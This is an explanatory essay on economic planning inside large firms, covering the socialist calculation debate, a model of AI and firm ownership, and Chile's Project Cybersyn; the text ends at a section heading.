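# Central and Distributed Coordination: The Evidence from Planning Algorithms inside Large Firms

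## Why large firms are compared with planned economies

In a planned economy an authority, usually a state, decides what people make and where it goes, instead of leaving those choices to buyers and sellers responding to prices. The Soviet Union is the usual example, and many people took its collapse as proof that large-scale planning fails. *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), by the left-wing writers Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, argues that this conclusion is wrong because the biggest companies in the capitalist world plan on a vast scale every day. Walmart, for example, decides which store gets a truckload of detergent instead of having its stores bid for it.

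Phillips and Rozworski set out the argument in Jacobin's *Yes, a Planned Economy Can Actually Work*. Inside Walmart, they write, managers tell workers what to do, departments work to targets set from above, and "goods flow by fiat". They take this as an answer to economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner could replace the information that market prices carry. They also cite Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, who thinks earlier state planners failed because they lacked information and that artificial intelligence and large amounts of data will make a planned economy possible within three decades.

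*We're Not Defending Walmart, We're Just Intrigued* (2019), an excerpt from the book, calls the company a villain for its low wages and union busting. It praises Walmart's logistics, however, and argues for putting that kind of planning under democratic control. It objects that the planners at Walmart and Amazon currently answer to nobody below them. People who have no interest in socialism can share that worry, because if planning tools work this well, they may also help to concentrate economic or political control in a few hands.

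### Coase's question and Simon's Martian

The observation behind the book is much older than Walmart's computers. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Ronald Coase (1937) began with the textbook view of his day, in which prices coordinate everything. If labour earns more in one use than in another, it moves until the gap closes. But inside a company, Coase pointed out, a workman moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to. He quoted the economist D. H. Robertson, who described companies as "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of cooperation that nobody directs. Coase then asked why anyone sets up a firm if prices can coordinate production without any organization.

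Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces those contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions, within certain limits, for a wage. This is most useful when nobody can specify the work exactly in advance, because the employer can settle the details later.

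Coase used the same reasoning to explain why one giant firm does not produce everything. As a manager takes on more transactions, each extra one tends to cost more to organize, and the manager makes more mistakes about where people and materials should go. A firm therefore stops growing when organizing one more transaction would cost as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm. It reaches that point sooner when its transactions are more varied or spread over a wider area. The telephone can let a firm grow larger, but Coase noted in a footnote that an invention that makes managing cheaper may also make buying and selling cheaper, so firms grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more. The same argument applies to forecasting algorithms.

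Coase also saw the political use of this comparison. To people who said that prices already solve the planners' problem, he replied that business people do a great deal of planning themselves, crediting the point to the economist Durbin. So Phillips and Rozworski had predecessors in the 1930s. But Coase noted a difference that counts against their argument. A state imposes its plan on an industry, while firms arise voluntarily, and an owner who organizes something badly can go back to buying it on the open market. This option limits bad planning within a company, but it doesn't exist when one plan covers the whole economy.

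In *Organizations and Markets*, Herbert Simon (1991) proposed that "organizational economy" describes modern industrial societies better than "market economy". He imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as solid green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the view would be green, because almost everyone is an employee. The visitor would report home about "large green areas interconnected by red lines" and would be surprised to hear this called a market economy (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs*, 2020).

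Simon sensibly limited the claim to developed countries. According to figures from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, cited in the same blog post, about 60% of the world's workers and about 90% of those in low-income countries have informal jobs, often working on their own or with their family.

The Martian's view is good evidence that much economic activity takes place under somebody's direction, but poor evidence that direction works better. By Simon's own account, the visitor would see mostly green over both the United States and the Soviet Union, so the picture cannot explain why the two economies fared so differently. The visitor would also see many green areas, each with its own plan, and some would absorb others or split apart, whereas one plan for everybody would appear as a single green area.

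### How big the plans are

Walmart's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) reports total revenues of $713.2 billion for the year ended January 31, 2026, more than 10,900 stores in 19 countries, and about 2.1 million employees. Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $716.9 billion for calendar 2025, including $128.7 billion from AWS, its cloud computing business, which has little to do with moving goods.

Writers use figures like these to compare firms with countries. Phillips and Rozworski write that Walmart, if it were a country, would have an economy roughly the size of Switzerland's. *People's Republic of Walmart*, Ebb Magazine's review of their book, compares the company's revenues with the GDP of Sweden or Switzerland, and with that of the Soviet Union in 1970 after adjustment for inflation. Even a hostile review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats the Swiss comparison without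 objection.

A firm's revenue is a bad comparison for a country's GDP because the two measure different things. GDP adds up value added, which is a producer's sales minus what it bought from others. If Walmart buys a television for $75 and sells it for $100, its revenue is $100, but its value added is at most $25, because the manufacturer and its suppliers produced the other $75.

The income statement in Walmart's earnings release of February 2026 allows the same sum for the whole company:

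- Revenue was $713.2 billion and the cost of the goods sold was $535.4 billion. That leaves $177.8 billion, or 25 cents on the dollar.
- Walmart also pays other firms for things like electricity and advertising out of that remainder, so $178 billion is closer to a ceiling than to an estimate.
- For a floor, one can build the figure up from its parts. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, counts a firm's value added as salaries plus pre-tax profits plus depreciation and amortization, as the union federation IndustriALL explained when it reported on an UNCTAD ranking. Walmart's pre-tax profit of $29.5 billion and its depreciation and amortization of $14.2 billion come to $43.7 billion, before any salaries.

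Walmart's income statement has no separate line for pay, so the exact figure lies somewhere between the two. It is well above the lower one, which leaves out the pay of 2.1 million people. A country whose GDP matched Walmart's revenue would produce about four times as much as Walmart does, or more.

Around 2000, a popular claim was that 51 of the world's 100 biggest economies were corporations. De Grauwe and Camerman (2003), in *Are multinationals really bigger than nations?*, redid the ranking by value added and found the companies "surprisingly small". Quiggin (2003), in *Factoid watch*, reports that their count put 37 corporations in the top 100 and only two, Walmart and Exxon, in the top 50. UNCTAD's *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002) counted 29 in the top 100.

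Walmart's revenue is a fair rough guide to the volume of goods whose movement it directs, and by that measure its planning is enormous. But Walmart mostly does not direct how its suppliers make those goods. The economist Max Sawicky, reviewing Phillips and Rozworski's book for The American Prospect (2019), describes central planning as a system in which an authority tells each enterprise what to produce, how to produce it and what to charge. He argues that Walmart and Amazon are in large part intermediaries, and that the markets around them have largely solved the planning problem already. Critics at the Cato Institute and in the journal article *Planned Economy and Economic Planning* make related arguments, and Phillips and Rozworski concede that prices remain an input to every corporate plan.

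### Three meanings of "central"

People who call Walmart centrally planned may mean that it pools information at the center, makes decisions there, or has a single owner. A Soviet-style economy had all three features, while companies combine them in different ways.

A retailer can collect every store's sales figures each night and still let each store manager choose how much to order. Under vendor-managed inventory, one of the practices to which Phillips and Rozworski attribute Walmart's success, the retailer shares its stock data with a separately owned supplier, which decides when to send more. The two firms share information without any change in ownership, and the decision moves away from the retailer's headquarters.

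Control over decisions can also be separate from ownership. Economists use the term decision right for the authority to make a given choice, such as setting a price or an order quantity. Inside firms, these rights usually determine what happens more than prices do, as Collins notes in *The importance of firms*, and firms often, but not always, give them to central authorities. In Coase's example of a department store, the management may assign floor space to each section or let the sections bid for it. Sears, the American retailer, tried something like the second method across the whole company when its chief executive, Edward Lampert, set up an internal market in which departments competed against each other. Sears had a single legal owner, but its decisions were deliberately spread among departments. Decisions can also be centralized when ownership is not, since a ride-hailing company can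 set the fare for a car that belongs to the driver.

Finally, knowing who owns an enterprise tells us little about who makes its decisions. Sawicky contrasts central planning with market socialism, in which workers control their own enterprises and those enterprises compete for customers. He finds that Phillips and Rozworski do not commit to either model. Their definition of planning covers any allocation that does not go through a market, whether centralized or decentralized.

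That breadth matters because what Walmart's record shows depends on which kind of centralization produced it. If the advantage comes from pooled information, a federation of independent shops with a shared database might do nearly as well. If it comes from having one body decide, the federation would do worse even with the same data. If it comes from a single owner's power to bargain with suppliers and hold down wages, it is weak evidence for planning. The term central coordination is best kept for cases where one body, such as a headquarters or its algorithm, makes decisions for many units. In distributed, or decentralized, coordination, the units decide for themselves and adjust to one another, often through prices.

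### What a fair test needs

Phillips and Rozworski offer one comparison, between Walmart's planning and the internal market Lampert set up at Sears, which they write led to secrecy, duplication, chaos and eventually bankruptcy. They may well be right about Sears, but the two firms differed in many ways besides who made the decisions, and we can't observe how Sears would have done in the same years under its old structure. Sawicky adds the problem of survivorship bias, since looking at Walmart leaves out firms that planned just as thoroughly but failed or never grew.

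A fair test would compare central coordination with a decentralized alternative that someone has actually tried, give both the same task, and judge them by an outcome that both sides of the debate accept. Each of these conditions is difficult to meet in practice.

Stocking a shelf and deciding how much steel a country should make are different tasks, so success at one is weak evidence about the other. An algorithm and a manager who both order milk for the same store face the same task, but a trial comparing them must also give the manager a fair chance. If the algorithm uses last night's sales from every store and the manager sees only the shelf in front of her, the trial measures the value of the data at least as much as the value of central decisions.

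The hardest part is choosing which outcome to measure. Profit can rise without any better planning, and Sawicky suspects that Walmart owes part of its success to squeezing workers and suppliers. Phillips and Rozworski would also reject profit, since half their case is that what is profitable and what is useful are not the same. The Cato reviewer cares most about long-run innovation, which a trial of a few months would not measure. Empty shelves, spoiled food and waiting times are easier to agree on, but they are much weaker evidence about a whole economy.

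Field experiments come closest to meeting these conditions. They randomly assign the new treatment to some products, stores or people, so a central algorithm and a local manager can work on the same problem in the same weeks. But they tend to be short, and each covers one narrow decision. Simulations can also hold the task constant and can run any alternative, but only in a world that a programmer made up. Platforms, the firms that connect independent buyers and sellers and set the rules of trade, are useful when one changes who sets the price, because both arrangements have then existed with real money at stake.

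When an organization moves decisions to its center or away from it, both arrangements have been used in practice, sometimes for years, though other things will have changed in the meantime. Statistics on thousands of firms can show whether firms that use more computing delegate more or less, and whether they are larger, but these statistics are weaker evidence of cause.

Other kinds of evidence don't compare the two methods directly. Theory can identify the conditions under which each method should perform better. Company documents explain how a planning system works, but in terms the company chose. Project Cybersyn, the Chilean government's attempt in 1971–1973 to help run state industry with a computer and a telex network, is the nearest real case to what Phillips and Rozworski hope for, but a coup ended it before anyone could run a proper comparison. Records of failure have Sawicky's problem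 in reverse, because the news covers plans that empty the shelves but seldom those that fill them.

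## Theoretical arguments about central planning and who should decide

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises published an article arguing that planners could not run a modern economy rationally. It started what economists call the socialist calculation debate, which is still going. Boettke, Candela and Truitt trace its first hundred years in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*. Mises, his ally Friedrich Hayek and the Polish socialist Oskar Lange argued about several different obstacles to planning, and computers help with some of them much more than with others. Many people remember the debate as being only about whether anyone could do that much arithmetic, a problem that a fast enough computer would solve.

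### Mises and the missing prices

Mises's argument against socialism does not depend on the old objection that nobody would want to take out the garbage. Klein (1996) explains in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* that Mises's problem remains even if everyone works as hard for a planner as for a private employer, because the planner still has to know what to tell people to do. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), who think that planning deserves another look, point out in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that Mises even granted the planners a finished list of the consumer goods that society wanted. The planners would still have to choose how to make everything on the list.

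Márton Kónya, in *Planned Economy and Economic Planning*, illustrates this with a railway between two cities separated by a mountain. A line through the mountain takes more engineering and less steel than a line around it. If both would serve passengers equally well, planners need to know whether steel or engineering is scarcer to choose between them. That depends on everything else people could make with them, such as tractors and frying pans, and on how much people want the food that the tractors help to grow. A private railway company doesn't need to work this out. It can compare what each route would cost in money, because the cost already reflects what other buyers would pay for the steel and the engineers.

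Mises thought that these prices could exist only where people own and trade capital goods, meaning the machines, buildings and materials used to make other things. If the state owned all of them, nobody would bid for them and they would have no prices. Some socialists had proposed counting hours of labor instead. Mises replied that this ignores every other kind of scarcity. Two production methods can take the same number of hours while one uses far more of a rare metal.

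### Lange's planning board

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown that planners could in principle calculate an efficient plan, and prices to go with it, by solving a large system of equations. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins answered that nobody could collect the data, or solve millions of equations in time to use the results. Lange's proposal of 1936 avoided the solving altogether. In Klein's summary it works like this:

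1. A Central Planning Board picks starting prices for everything, which can be arbitrary.
2. The board orders each manager of a state enterprise to use the cheapest mix of inputs at those prices, and to keep producing until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
3. People buy the consumer goods they like, and the prices of those goods move freely.
4. The board watches for shortages and surpluses, raises or lowers the prices of capital goods to match, and repeats the process.

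Lange's scheme mixes central and distributed coordination. The board sets the prices of capital goods, but the managers decide how much to make and how to make it. A ride-hailing company does something similar when it sets the fare and lets drivers choose whether to work.

Mises was not persuaded, because he thought Lange had solved the easier half of the problem, which was how to manage an existing factory by a rule. Somebody also has to decide whether to build the factory, close it or try a product that nobody has made before, and in a market economy investors do this by risking their own money on a guess about the future. Mises wrote that a state cannot ask people to "play speculation and investment". Lange had a chance to test his idea as chairman of the Polish Economic Council in the 1950s, but Klein notes that he never tried it.

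### Hayek and the man on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind ever has all the facts relevant to planning an economy. If one did, he conceded, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But the facts are scattered among millions of people, and many concern what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place". He gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. The shipper's work is useful, but the knowledge it depends on might be worthless a week later.

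Hayek thought that a central authority could not collect this kind of knowledge as statistics. Producing a statistic means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. He concluded that planners would have to find a way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

But the man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that prices provide this knowledge, and used tin as his example. If somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, the price rises. Users of tin then economize on it or switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Most of these people never learn what happened, and they need to know only that tin has become more expensive.

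Modern data has weakened one part of this argument. A retailer's database can hold a separate record for every item in every store on every day, so nobody has to combine the data for milk in Cleveland and Denver. The argument holds up better for knowledge that nobody has recorded. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people can't easily put into words. Some doesn't exist until people act, since a shopper may not know what she would pay for a new product until she sees it on a shelf. Boettke and Candela (2023) build on this last point in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, arguing that better computing cannot replace the discovery that happens when firms compete. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, they call the market "a social learning process".

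Hayek did not think that logic alone could settle whether central or distributed planning works better. He wrote that the answer depends mainly on which makes fuller use of existing knowledge, and that this depends on whether it is easier to bring scattered knowledge to one authority or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. New technology could change the answer in either direction.

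### What a faster computer answers

In 1967 Lange wrote that answering Hayek and Robbins would now be much simpler, because he could put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He described the market as an old-fashioned computing device, but allowed that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer and that planners would have to leave those to the market.

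A fast computer overcomes the objection that nobody could solve the equations. It also removes the need for Lange's trial and error, which would have been slow and caused real shortages. But it doesn't collect the unrecorded facts Hayek described or show which untried product is worth building a factory for.

A computer can produce something very like the prices that Mises said a central planner would lack. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when inputs and outputs rise in fixed proportion to each other. The solution also gives a shadow price for each scarce resource, which is how much one more unit of it would be worth to the plan.

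A bakery has 100 hours of oven time a week. A batch of bread takes one hour and earns $50 after ingredients, and a batch of cakes takes two hours and earns $80. The best plan is to bake only bread. One more oven hour would earn another $50, so the shadow price of oven time is $50 an hour, even though nobody has ever bought or sold any. The baker can use this price to judge a new recipe, which is worth making only if it earns more than $50 per oven hour. This fits Hayek's claim that even a single mind with all the facts would need "rates of equivalence" between scarce resources. Large retailers use shadow prices when they plan their stock.

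Whether anyone could compute such prices for a whole country is a separate matter. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take. The best guarantee he could find for linear programming was that the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error that the planner will tolerate. If the constraints grow along with the quantities, the work grows like n^3.5. A problem a thousand times bigger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

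Shalizi estimated how long it would take to compute a plan for the Soviet economy, which by one estimate had 12 million different products in 1983. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and he generously assumed one second. But a plan must treat a coat in Smolensk and a coat in Moscow as different products, because coats have to be transported. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and because solving time grows faster than the number of variables, a single plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

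He also checked the obvious ways out:

- Planners might accept a rougher plan, but this saves very little time, because the error enters the formula only through a logarithm.
- They might compute only the prices and let people trade at them. As far as anyone knew, finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan.
- They might split the economy into parts and solve each one separately. This would be much faster, but the parts all compete for the same workers, so the separate answers would not fit together. Shalizi remarked that each part would then look a lot like a firm, and the misfit between them a lot like a market.

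Planners have a reasonable reply to the arithmetic. Dapprich and Greenwood report that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott designed a planning algorithm whose running time, in his tests, seemed to grow only like n × log(n). He projected that a supercomputer could produce a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. Shalizi's 12 billion variables are 60 times as many. The job would take a little over a day if Cockshott's growth rate held up at that size, and about 70 years if running time grew like n^3.5. Feasibility therefore depends mostly on the growth rate, and Shalizi's n^3.5 is an upper limit for any linear problem, including much harder ones than a real economy might pose. However, planners have tried these methods only on small test economies. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found it trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000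 final goods on ordinary hardware, but that is far fewer than 12 million.

Computing time now looks like the weakest of the objections. Fixed costs pose a harder mathematical problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel whether it carries one passenger or a hundred, and planners can't schedule half a flight. Linear programming assumes that activities can be divided this way, and Shalizi pointed out that no general-purpose method copes well with large problems where they can't. He added that markets also handle fixed costs badly, since they tend to produce monopolies.

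### Who chooses the goal

The bakery's plan depended on bread earning $50 a batch. If bread earned $30, the best plan would be to bake only cakes, and an oven hour would be worth $40. A computer needs weights like these before it can calculate any plan of this kind, and telling it to find the best plan does not provide them.

A firm uses profit to weight its products against each other. It can work out how many extra diapers it would have to sell to make up for selling one fewer towel, because both bring in money. Shalizi thinks planning works inside firms because profit gives them a goal that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". Planners of a whole economy can't use profit this way, because they would be setting the prices that determine it.

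Someone has to decide what goes into a central plan. Phillips and Rozworski, who cite Walmart as proof that planning works, want that decision made democratically. Shalizi worries that citizens could vote only on a summary of the plan, such as how much goes to housing and how much to clothing, while a planning office filled in millions of details. Because those details favor some people's wants over others', the office would be making political choices that nobody had voted on. A dictator would have to delegate the details too. Kónya goes further and argues that a single plan by its nature requires obedience, so the strict hierarchy inside Walmart comes from planning and not, as Phillips and Rozworski think, from the pursuit of profit.

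Shalizi also criticizes markets. Like planners, they weigh people's wants, but they do so by how much money each person has.

In the most developed socialist proposals, planners learn what people want through something very like shops. In a design by Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell, which Dapprich and Greenwood describe, planners raise the price of any consumer good that runs short and lower the price of any that piles up. They then plan to make more of any good that sells for more than it costs to make. Cockshott and Cottrell measure cost in labor, while Dapprich uses shadow prices. This is a good answer to the claim that planners could never learn what people want, as long as wants change little from month to month.

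Samothrakis would limit planning to necessities such as food, shelter and electricity because demand for them changes slowly. He calls the objection that planners would not know what to produce "still very valid", but thinks it is weak for goods that nearly everyone needs.

### Firms plan with other people's prices

These arguments also apply to companies, and here the critics of Phillips and Rozworski have their best reply.

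Klein explains the problem through transfer prices, the prices that one part of a company charges another. When one division makes a component that another uses, headquarters has to price the component to learn which division is profitable. If other firms sell the same component, headquarters can use their price. Otherwise, the company has to add a margin to the cost or let the two divisions negotiate. When headquarters sets the price itself, it does roughly what Lange's board would do, but it has outside prices for most other things, which limit its errors.

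The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard concluded from this in 1962 that no firm can be both the only maker and the only user of a capital good, because it could not tell whether it was wasting money on it. He called a made-up transfer price "only an arbitrary symbol". He thought each further market the firm absorbed would make its accounts less reliable, and a single firm that owned everything would face the same problem as Mises's planners, whether it was created by revolution or by mergers. On this view, the Soviet Union kept going only because its planners could look up prices in the capitalist world.

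Kónya applies the same reasoning to Walmart. The company has no internal market for its trucks, but it knows what trucking costs because others buy and sell it. If it were the only owner of trucks, it would have to guess the cost from the price of some other kind of transport. He describes Walmart and Amazon as having "huge scale, little depth" because they handle an enormous range of goods, but mostly at the last step, after other firms have made them. Mises thought that a planned economy could distribute finished consumer goods, and that the hard part was the earlier stages of production.

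Dapprich and Greenwood reply that shadow prices could replace market prices. Boettke and Candela object that planning models take as given which of the many possible ways to make something are worth using, which markets have to discover. But Dapprich's model starts with a wide range of technically possible methods and computes which are economical. Planners could rerun it whenever conditions changed, every day if necessary. People in factories would use the prices, along with what they know about their own machines, to look for better methods, much as they do in a market.

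They concede, however, that the model has several limits. It plans for whole sectors, not for individual firms or places, so it misses the detail that Hayek cared about. It doesn't explain why anyone would look for better methods without owning part of the result. It can also choose only among methods that somebody has already thought of and described honestly. Shalizi noted that people will lie to planners about what they have and can produce, and that there is no good mathematical way to deal with this.

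The objection about outside prices is a strong one against inferring from Walmart's success that a national plan would work. Walmart's planners take their weights from what shoppers pay and their costs from what suppliers charge, so their success is no evidence that anyone could do without those prices. The objection is weaker as a proof that planning without markets in capital goods is impossible. If the planners keep a market for consumer goods and have an honest list of production methods, a computer can work out what steel and engineers are worth. Serious doubts remain about honesty, incentives and new ideas, but they don't show that such planning is logically impossible.

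Rothbard's limit on the size of firms is even more doubtful. Klein admitted there was little empirical work on whether firms with market-based transfer prices do better. He also observed that innovating firms are especially likely to use components that nobody else makes. Their accounts may well be muddled as a result, but this plainly doesn't stop them from innovating.

These arguments about central planning have little bearing on who should decide inside a company, because a headquarters algorithm and a store manager face the same outside prices when ordering milk.

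### A model of who should own what

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, built a model that does address that choice, and used it to work out how very capable AI would affect Hayek's argument. They started from the property rights theory of the firm, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed. In this theory, contracts can't cover everything, so the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out. Ownership also gives people something to fall back on if they quarrel with their partners, which makes them more willing to put effort into the business.

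A hypothetical business has a headquarters and two café managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighborhood likes to eat, and headquarters can put effort into its own side of the business. No contract can specify this effort. Afterwards the three divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, which gives each one the average of what he or she adds on joining the business, taken over every possible order in which the three could join.

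There are six possible orders. For one of the managers they work out as follows:

- In two of them she arrives last, and her effort adds to the complete business. It makes no difference who owns the cafés, because all the assets are there.
- In one she joins headquarters before the other manager does. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, and this multiplies the value of her extra effort by λ. If the managers own the cafés, only hers is available and there is no gain.
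- In three she arrives before headquarters and has nobody to work with. If she owns her café, her extra effort is still worth a fraction α of what it would be worth with headquarters. If she doesn't own it, her effort is worth nothing.

Count the value of her extra effort as 1 when she works with headquarters and a single café. Then central ownership gives her an incentive of λ/6, and local ownership gives her 1/6 + α/2, leaving out the part that is the same in both. The first is larger when

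λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always tries harder when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold everyone tries harder under central ownership and total output is higher. If a manager could achieve 20% as much alone (α = 0.2), coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to pass the threshold.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to be better. When λ is below the threshold, the managers may put in less effort under central ownership, but headquarters still puts in more, and central ownership can still be better if headquarters' effort matters enough. So a λ below the threshold does not show that local ownership is better.

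To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then assumed that each café is useless without its manager's knowledge and that she cannot pass this knowledge on. Owning the second café then does not benefit headquarters unless the second manager is there too, so λ drops out of the comparison. The managers try harder when they own their cafés and headquarters tries equally hard either way, so local ownership is better however large the gains from coordination are.

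In the model, AI makes the knowledge transferable. The paper predicts that AI will digitize old records, extract the habits of skilled workers from recordings of their work, and find patterns that no person would notice. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but the paper argues that Walmart can now know this better by analyzing its sales data. Once the knowledge can move with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

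### How much headquarters can handle

Even with all the data, headquarters may not be able to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extended the model to N units, of which headquarters can process only K. It gets the gain from coordination at those K units and gets nothing extra at the others. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two cafés and K = 2 this turns back into 1 + 3α. For a firm with 100 units, the thresholds are:

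| What a manager achieves alone (α) | Headquarters processes 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

In the top row, a headquarters that can handle only 20 units has to make each manager's effort six times as valuable, which would be difficult for a café chain. If better computers let it handle all 100 units, it only has to make that effort a little over 20% more valuable.

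The result depends on the assumption that the gain λ is the same whichever units headquarters coordinates and however many there are, so linking two cafés in one town helps each as much as linking a hundred across a continent. The authors call this simplification "quite strong" and suggest reading λ as a lower bound on the gain.

They also list reasons why decisions might stay local:

- Systems that learn from past data do well on common situations and can fail on rare ones, where people on the spot may judge better.
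- Signals take time to travel. A Mars rover has to act by itself because instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive, and some trading and military decisions need an answer within milliseconds.
- Contracts remain incomplete even between machines. No one can foresee every situation, so an AI agent at the edge of a network may need the authority to act when something unexpected happens.
- Laws may require a human decision or block a merger, and people may simply prefer a human judge.

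Brynjolfsson and Hitzig forecast that these exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but this does not follow from the model. They add that rising concentration in American industry is consistent with their argument, and worry that economic centralization will spill over into politics.

### Knowledge that travels the other way

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralize decisions but doubts that it has to. Much tacit knowledge is already at headquarters. In a franchise chain, headquarters has the skill in marketing and supply chains, while the manual already spells out much of the local job. If AI can transfer a café manager's knowledge to headquarters, it can also transfer headquarters' knowledge to the manager. An independent restaurant owner could then forecast demand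 and manage stock with methods that used to require a large company's resources. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could decentralize decisions in this way, but think central ownership still has the advantage where the units depend heavily on one another.

In the model, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α. How much this matters depends on where a firm starts. If AI raised both K from 20 to 100 and α from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold would still fall from 6.0 to 1.8. But a retailer whose computers already track every store starts in the last column of the table, where K has no room to rise, so the same change in α would raise the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8. AI might therefore favor local decisions in the firms that have planned centrally the longest.

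Goldfarb also argues that small firms can coordinate without a common owner. Sellers on Amazon's marketplace or Shopify, a service for running online shops, get tools for logistics, payments and analysis while making their own business decisions. The model excludes this possibility by assumption, since the gain λ appears only when headquarters owns the assets. If independent sellers could get most of the same gain from a platform while keeping their own fallback, the threshold would no longer determine whether headquarters should own the assets. The platform's operator might still gain considerable power over the sellers.

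His argument depends on many people having access to good AI, which he thinks is likely if several competing models remain available. He also has "quibbles" with the step from a model of headquarters and managers to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He is right, because the model has no planning board or market prices and so can explain at most how a company should divide ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give no measurements of λ, α or K for any real company. Economists can use the formula to predict the direction of a change's effect, but not to decide whether the store manager or headquarters should order the milk.

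## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971–1973

In 1971 the government of Chile was taking over companies faster than it could manage them. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, wanted to bring major industries into state ownership while keeping elections, a free press and the rule of law. By the end of 1971 the state had acquired all the major mining firms and 68 other companies.

*The State Machine* (Medina 2005), the thesis that grew into the book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), describes how untidy the nationalization was. Fewer than a quarter of the firms the state took over in Allende's first year had been on its list for nationalization, partly because workers sometimes seized their factories without permission. The government appointed managers, called interventors, and divided the posts equally among the parties in its coalition, whether or not each party had enough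 capable people. Some interventors were good at the job, but others were unqualified or corrupt, and some workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

CORFO, the state development agency, had to manage all this. Its general technical manager, Fernando Flores, was a 28-year-old engineer who had read the books of Stafford Beer, a British consultant. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to running companies. Flores wrote to him for advice in July 1971, and by November Beer was in Santiago explaining his ideas to Allende. According to Beer, the president insisted that the system be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic".

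### An alarm with a time limit

Beer modelled organizations on the human nervous system, which keeps the heart beating without any conscious decision. He thought every organization able to survive had five levels. The units at the bottom do the work and mostly run themselves. Above them, one level carries information between the units, one manages daily operations, one plans for the future and one sets the overall direction. Each working unit also has five levels of its own. A factory, for example, is a unit within a larger organization such as CORFO, which is in turn part of the nation.

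Project Cybersyn, whose name combines "cybernetics" and "synergy", was Beer's attempt to build this for Chile's nationalized industries. On paper it works like this:

1. Engineers visit a factory, draw a flowchart of its production and choose five to seven figures to watch. These usually cover energy, the main raw materials and the share of workers who turn up, which serves as a measure of "social unease". The engineers also set a normal range for each figure and a time within which the factory should be able to recover from trouble.
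2. Every day the factory sends its figures to CORFO by telex, a machine for sending typed messages over long distances. Staff there punch them onto cards and feed the cards into a mainframe computer.
3. A program called Cyberstride discards the figures that look normal.
4. If a figure looks abnormal, the program issues a warning, which only the factory's interventor receives. He can deal with the problem however he likes until the recovery time runs out.
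5. If the problem is still there, the warning goes up to the committee for the whole sector, such as textiles. After that it goes to CORFO's general management and finally to its senior officials, who can move resources or intervene in production.

A mill that runs low on cotton might have three days to find more. If the interventor finds another supplier in that time, nobody above him needs to hear about the shortage. If he doesn't, the factory loses the right to decide how to handle it.

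The recovery time therefore determines how centralized the system is. With a recovery time of zero, headquarters hears about every problem immediately, and with an unlimited one, the factories handle every problem themselves. Beer called the choice of these times "designing freedom", but it was made by engineers from CORFO and from INTEC, a state technology institute, rather than by the factories.

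Soviet planners told each factory in advance what to produce, while Cybersyn was meant to show headquarters which factories needed attention. Medina describes a proposal by Soviet scientists for thousands of local computer centers that would send data to 30 to 50 larger ones, which would in turn feed a single center in Moscow. Researchers later realized that the system would have to handle about 50 million variables. Cybersyn would have needed at most about 2,940, with up to seven from each of about 420 firms.

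That number is small because Cybersyn did not calculate a plan. It didn't solve for the best use of steel or produce shadow prices, so it could not test Lange's claim that a computer could solve the planners' equations. Beer's design mainly gave factories the freedom to fix problems, but it did not free them from the government's goals. Allende said that he would always favor a centralized economy and that companies would have to conform to the government's planning.

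### Four parts in different states of completion

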